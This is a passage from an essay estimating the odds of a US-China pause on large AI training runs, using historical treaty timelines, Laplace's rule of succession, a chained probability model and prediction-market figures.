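| No disaster like Hiroshima | Agreement somewhat down until a disaster happens | Weak | Reactor closures after Chernobyl and Fukushima |
| Disagreement about the danger | Agreement, compliance and duration down, but compliance well up if both governments come to fear their own systems | Weak, mostly theory | Recombinant DNA moratorium |
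| Few producers of advanced chips | Compliance and duration up for some years, agreement up or down depending on the cap | Moderate | Encryption export controls |

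## From past cases to a probability: a worked forecast

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, used past treaties to forecast an agreement on AI between the United States and China. His hypothetical agreement would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI systems with harmful aims of their own. Inspectors and monitoring features in chips would check compliance, and members would keep chips from countries that stayed out. Guest asked whether the two governments would begin serious talks and how long they would take to sign an agreement, but he had historical data only for the second question.

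### How long agreements take

Guest chose five reference classes and weighted them by how relevant he thought they were.

| Reference class | Weight | Mean time to agree |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet and US-Russian agreements on strategic nuclear arms | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements on a major category of nuclear weapons, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 20% | 3.9 years |
| Inspection agreements between richer countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency | 20% | 9.4 years |
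| Agreements among several countries since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| The subset of those that concerned security and that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average is

(0.1 × 3.4) + (0.2 × 3.9) + (0.2 × 9.4) + (0.2 × 2.9) + (0.3 × 3.2) = 4.54 years

The inspection agreements account for 1.88 of those years, more than any other class. The other four weights add up to 0.8, so without the inspection agreements the average is 2.66 ÷ 0.8, or about 3.3 years. Whether they count as similar cases therefore changes the average by more than a year.

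There are good arguments for both choices. The agency's inspection agreements were not deals between rivals, and when one was slow, the government may simply have been in no hurry, as with North Korea. But they are the only agreements in the table entirely about inspection, which an AI deal would need and which rivals have found hardest to accept.

The averages are not directly comparable because the timing starts at different points. Guest timed the nuclear arms agreements from the start of formal talks, the inspection agreements from the date a country joined the treaty, and the other two classes from the first written proposal. Some agreements also appear in more than one class.

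All five classes include only agreements that governments concluded. They leave out failed proposals such as the Baruch Plan, which nobody signed, so the average shows how long successful talks took, not how long talks usually take to succeed. A mean also hides very fast cases. If one deal took three months and another took six years, their mean would be about three years, which is far from both. The Washington naval treaty, the obvious fast case, is not in the table because it predates every class.

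Guest then adjusted the average by judgment. He expected frightened leaders to negotiate faster than usual, but he thought AI somewhat harder to verify than nuclear weapons and noted that international agreements had become rarer since the Cold War. His final estimate was four years from alarm to signature, with a 90 percent chance of it taking between two and eight.

He pictured a lognormal distribution, in which halving the time is as likely as doubling it. If four years is the median, the chance of a signature within *t* years is

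Φ(ln(*t* ÷ 4) ÷ 0.42)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 5 percent within two years, about 25 percent within three and 70 percent within five. Within one year it gives roughly one chance in 2,000, which is much too low for something that five naval powers managed in three months. Guest offered a range and not an exact curve, so it would be unfair to hold him to its far end. But people who want a pause within a year are asking about exactly that end, and his method has little to tell them.

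### Whether serious talks begin

Guest put the chance of serious talks with China at about 40 percent. He thought it 60 percent likely that the United States and some allies would informally agree on what to ask of China, and 70 percent likely that serious talks would follow if they did. Multiplying the two gives 42 percent.

That figure depends on two large assumptions: that political leaders and the public in both countries have already become worried enough about AI to make extreme measures possible, and that at least ten specialists are working mainly on getting an agreement. Guest also defined "serious" strictly, requiring both governments to want a deal so much that they would eventually sign one unless an AI catastrophe came first.

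The current dialogue between Washington and Beijing falls well short of this. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends a dialogue in which the two sides compare how they assess and handle specific risks, and it states that such a dialogue is not a negotiation. The September 2026 arrangement looks much like that. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought the modest results of that month's summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

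Neither the 60 nor the 70 percent came from past cases. Guest looked for data on how often proposed agreements become real ones and was more than 90 percent confident that nobody had published a good dataset. Forecasters know roughly how long successful talks last, but have no reliable figure for how often talks succeed.

### Turning five cases into a percentage

Without a dataset, a forecaster can count a few cases by hand. One example is a set of five attempts by rival great powers to limit arms: the Washington naval conference, the failed naval talks in Geneva in 1927, the Baruch Plan, the nuclear test talks of 1958 to 1963, and the US-Soviet missile talks that ended in 1972. Three of the five produced a treaty.

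A success rate of three in five suggests 60 percent, but raw rates behave badly in small samples. Two successes in two attempts would suggest that failure is impossible. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, avoids this. After *k* successes in *n* attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is

(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

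The formula follows from assuming that, before any evidence, every success rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely. This assumption has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For three successes in five attempts, the formula gives 4 ÷ 7, or 57 percent.

The test talks are the doubtful case, because they produced only a partial ban. If the forecaster counts them as a failure, the record is two successes in five and the estimate falls to 3 ÷ 7, or 43 percent. Adding the failed disarmament conference of 1932 to the original five cases instead would give 50 percent. Each of these ways of counting is defensible.

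Five cases also leave a lot of room for error. Under the rule's own assumptions, three successes in five give a 90 percent chance that the true success rate is between about 27 and 85 percent. The starting assumption favors a pause, because with no cases at all the rule gives 50 percent, which is high for an event that has never happened.

### A chain of four steps

Suppose we want to forecast whether the United States and China will become alarmed about AI by the end of 2028, begin serious talks, sign a pause on large training runs within three years of becoming alarmed, and both keep to it for two years. Each step needs a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

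**The 35 percent chance of alarm is an assumption.** The nearest published figures come from a survey of AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave about a one in four chance that such an event, if it occurs, would come by 2031, which works out to 16 percent overall.

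An event of that size might not be enough, since 50 deaths in a transport accident would not necessarily change policy. But governments could also become alarmed without a disaster, as Guest recognised when he defined alarm by its political effect rather than its cause. The heads of leading AI companies are already asking for limits. The 35 percent figure allows for that, but it is a guess.

**Serious talks: 40 percent, from Guest.** This is a published estimate, but it rests on his judgment.

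**Signature within three years: 25 percent, calculated from Guest's range.** It inherits the weaknesses of his reference classes.

**The assumed probability of compliance for two years is 60 percent.** Four past halts are reasonably similar: the battleship treaty, the test moratorium of 1958, the treaty of 1963 and the American and Russian halt on testing since 1992. All four lasted at least two years, so the rule of succession gives 5 ÷ 6, or 83 percent. AI's rapid progress and the possibility of secret cheating justify a lower figure, though the record doesn't show how much lower. Compliance would also depend on the terms of the deal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys existing agreements and lists possible conditions for relaxing the limits. Governments might find two years easier to accept if they knew from the start that the pause would end then.

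Multiplying the four steps gives

0.35 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.021

or about 2 percent. The chance of a signature, whether or not the parties then comply, is 3.5 percent.

The table shows what happens when one input changes and the other three stay where they are.

| Step | Central estimate | Range tried | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm by the end of 2028 | 35% (assumed) | 15–60% | 0.9–3.6% |
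| Serious talks | 40% (Guest) | 15–70% | 0.8–3.7% |
| Signature within three years | 25% (calculated from Guest) | 5–52% | 0.4–4.4% |
| Compliance for two years | 60% (assumed) | 40–83% | 1.4–2.9% |

Two of the ranges come partly from Guest's numbers. The probability of serious talks would rise to 70 percent if America's allies had already agreed among themselves. The low figure for signature applies if negotiators have only two years. The high figure applies if the forecaster drops the slow inspection agreements and shortens Guest's four years in proportion, to about 2.9 years.

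The forecast depends most on the probability of signature in time. Because the probabilities are multiplied, doubling any one of them doubles the result, and the estimates for signature vary the most in proportion. The highest figure tried for signature is about ten times the lowest, while the highest for compliance is only twice the lowest. If leaders moved as fast as they did in 1921 and signature became 90 percent likely, the final probability would be 7.6 percent. A forecaster should therefore spend much more time studying what makes negotiations fast than whether governments would cheat.

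The result ranges from about 0.05 percent with every input at its lowest to 18 percent with every input at its highest. The 2 percent estimate is useful mainly for showing where disagreements about a pause come from, and is not reliable enough to quote as a finding.

### The steps are linked

The calculation's inputs are rough, but a more serious problem is that it treats all alarmed governments as equally alarmed. The fear that leads governments to negotiate would probably also make them sign sooner and cheat less.

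Suppose that alarm is severe in half of the worlds where it occurs and mild in the other half. Severe alarm means that both governments fear their own AI systems could escape control.

| | Severe alarm | Mild alarm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious talks | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Signature within three years | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Compliance for two years | 80% | 40% | 60% |

The averages are the same as before, but the total rises from 2.1 to 3.5 percent. Severe alarm contributes 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 3.4 percent, and mild alarm adds 0.1 percent. Two governments that have signed a pause are very likely to be severely alarmed, so 60 percent is too low for their compliance. Long chains of steps tend to produce numbers that are too small because people estimate each step for a typical case and forget that the earlier steps have already removed most of the typical cases.

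In this example, nearly all the chance of a pause that holds comes from severe alarm. A forecaster could therefore learn more by estimating how likely both governments are to fear their own systems than by refining the other numbers.

Some links in the chain work against a pause. If a sudden Chinese advance alarms Washington, the US may respond by speeding up. The chain also leaves out other routes to a deal. Guest thought that fear in one country might be enough, because that country could offer the other something in return. Governments have also signed arms treaties partly to save money. Each extra route adds a little to the total probability.

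### What forecasters do with past cases

*Structured analogies* improved forecasts in Green and Armstrong's experiment, but people who look at historical data may still mostly keep their first opinion. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They estimated the chance that the US government would direct and acquire the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming someone in the United States built one by the end of 2035.

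The organisers grouped 35 past American innovations into five reference classes and calculated how often the government had led the projects in each. The share was 78 percent for very expensive projects, 63 percent for ambitious scientific ones, 57 percent for dual-use technologies, 40 percent for general-purpose technologies and 23 percent for earlier AI systems. AI belongs in all five classes, so the estimate could differ by as much as 55 percentage points depending on which one was used. A statistical model that weighted the classes equally produced an estimate of 59 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 21 to 88 percent.

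Participants first gave their own estimates, then saw the data and one another's reasons, and finally discussed the question. Eight of the eleven raised their estimates because of the data, but the average final estimate was 34 percent, still far below the model's figure. The organisers found that the changes were fairly small on average and that participants ended slightly less certain than they began. First estimates also explained 90 percent of the variation in final ones, though that alone would not prove that people changed their estimates little, because the figure would be just as high if everyone had raised theirs by the same amount, however large.

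They may have been right to resist. Several expected the government to leave AI to private companies, or thought the technology would arrive before officials could organise a project. A count of past innovations reflects neither point. Nobody can yet say who was closer, because the event has not happened. But the workshop suggests that even after a group looks at history, its forecast still consists largely of the opinions people brought with them. The same would probably be true of a panel asked about an AI pause.

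Subject expertise doesn't clearly make forecasts more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 169 people's forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject specialists did about equally well overall.

An earlier exercise shows how quickly the assumptions behind a forecast can go out of date. In 2023 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause, brought together about 20 forecasters and specialists. On average, five or six people answered each question, and the organisers warned readers not to treat the results as authoritative. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries in 2026, and the outcry leads to a treaty banning the largest training runs.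 China joins to keep its access to chips. But the scenario assumed that China was at least five years behind and had no model as good as GPT-4. The real gap is estimated at six to twelve months, which would give China much less reason to accept those terms.

### What forecasters say now

The closest published question to a US-China pause is on Metaculus, where forecasters in June 2026 gave a 9 percent chance that the two countries would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. The four-step chain gives a 3.5 percent chance of a signature, even though it allows until 2031. It would give 9 percent if the chance of signature within three years of alarm were 64 percent and the other inputs stayed the same.

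Part of the gap may come from the question's wording, because an agreement to "limit" development could be much weaker than a halt. The chain probably also gives too low a probability, because it includes only one route to a deal and its steps are linked. It seems sensible to move the forecast some way towards the platform's figure.

Forecasters give looser outcomes higher odds. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 16 percent chance that the United States and China would both be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030, and 25 percent by 2035, though only 22 people had answered. The forecasts for the same question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, were 20 and 30 percent a year earlier. These figures are too high to use for a pause because a treaty that only monitors AI would count.

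Small differences in wording can also change the forecast a lot. In August 2025, Metaculus' question collection *Forecasting AI Futures* included a version about whether the two countries would have *signed* such a treaty. The forecasts were 26 percent for 2030 and 40 percent for 2035, compared with 16 and 25 percent for the version about being party to one. Some difference is reasonable because governments sign treaties they never ratify, as the United States and China did with the nuclear test ban, but the 15-point gap for 2035 looks more like the result of different people answering.

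The highest probability for an actual halt comes from Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, which gave 23 percent in March 2026 for a moratorium by the end of 2033. Its rules require a formal international agreement or coordinated policy that stops training or deployment above some threshold, with serious enforcement. Those odds were nearly as high as the ones Metaculus gave for a treaty that monitors AI by 2035, though a moratorium is far more demanding. Manifold's users bet play money, and few of them had traded in this market. Its price deserves little weight, because theory and experience both show that markets become more accurate with more bettors (*Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything*, Asterisk, 2026).

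Forecasters think action by one government is much more likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034.

Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster who correctly expected governments to step in would still have scored nothing. Restricting a release is also a much smaller step than halting development, so the survey is better evidence that governments will intervene than that they will impose a pause.

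Forecasts about companies have moved faster. In June 2025, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) gave a 2.5 percent chance that one of the three would announce a safety pause on all training runs above a certain size before 2026. A year later, a market shown in Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* gave a 13 percent chance that one of four companies would pause any training or development for safety reasons before 2027. Anthropic's decision to put off training its next model until at least January seems to be the kind of event that market described. This doesn't prove the traders wrong, since events with a 13 percent chance happen, but it shows how much can change within six months.

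The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (Brandt and Segal) describes a deal between Washington and Beijing as the most likely route to a binding agreement, and reports that more than 70 percent of respondents name a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. These findings don't give the probability of a deal or an accident, but they support putting alarm at the start of the chain. More than 80 percent of the same experts expect AI governance to be fragmented.

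Most of these forecasts predate the company leaders' appeals and the midterm elections of autumn 2026. Forecasters might now give higher odds, particularly for a US law. The case for a large increase is weaker for a US-China agreement, because Trump and Xi met twice in the same months without agreeing to limit any training run.
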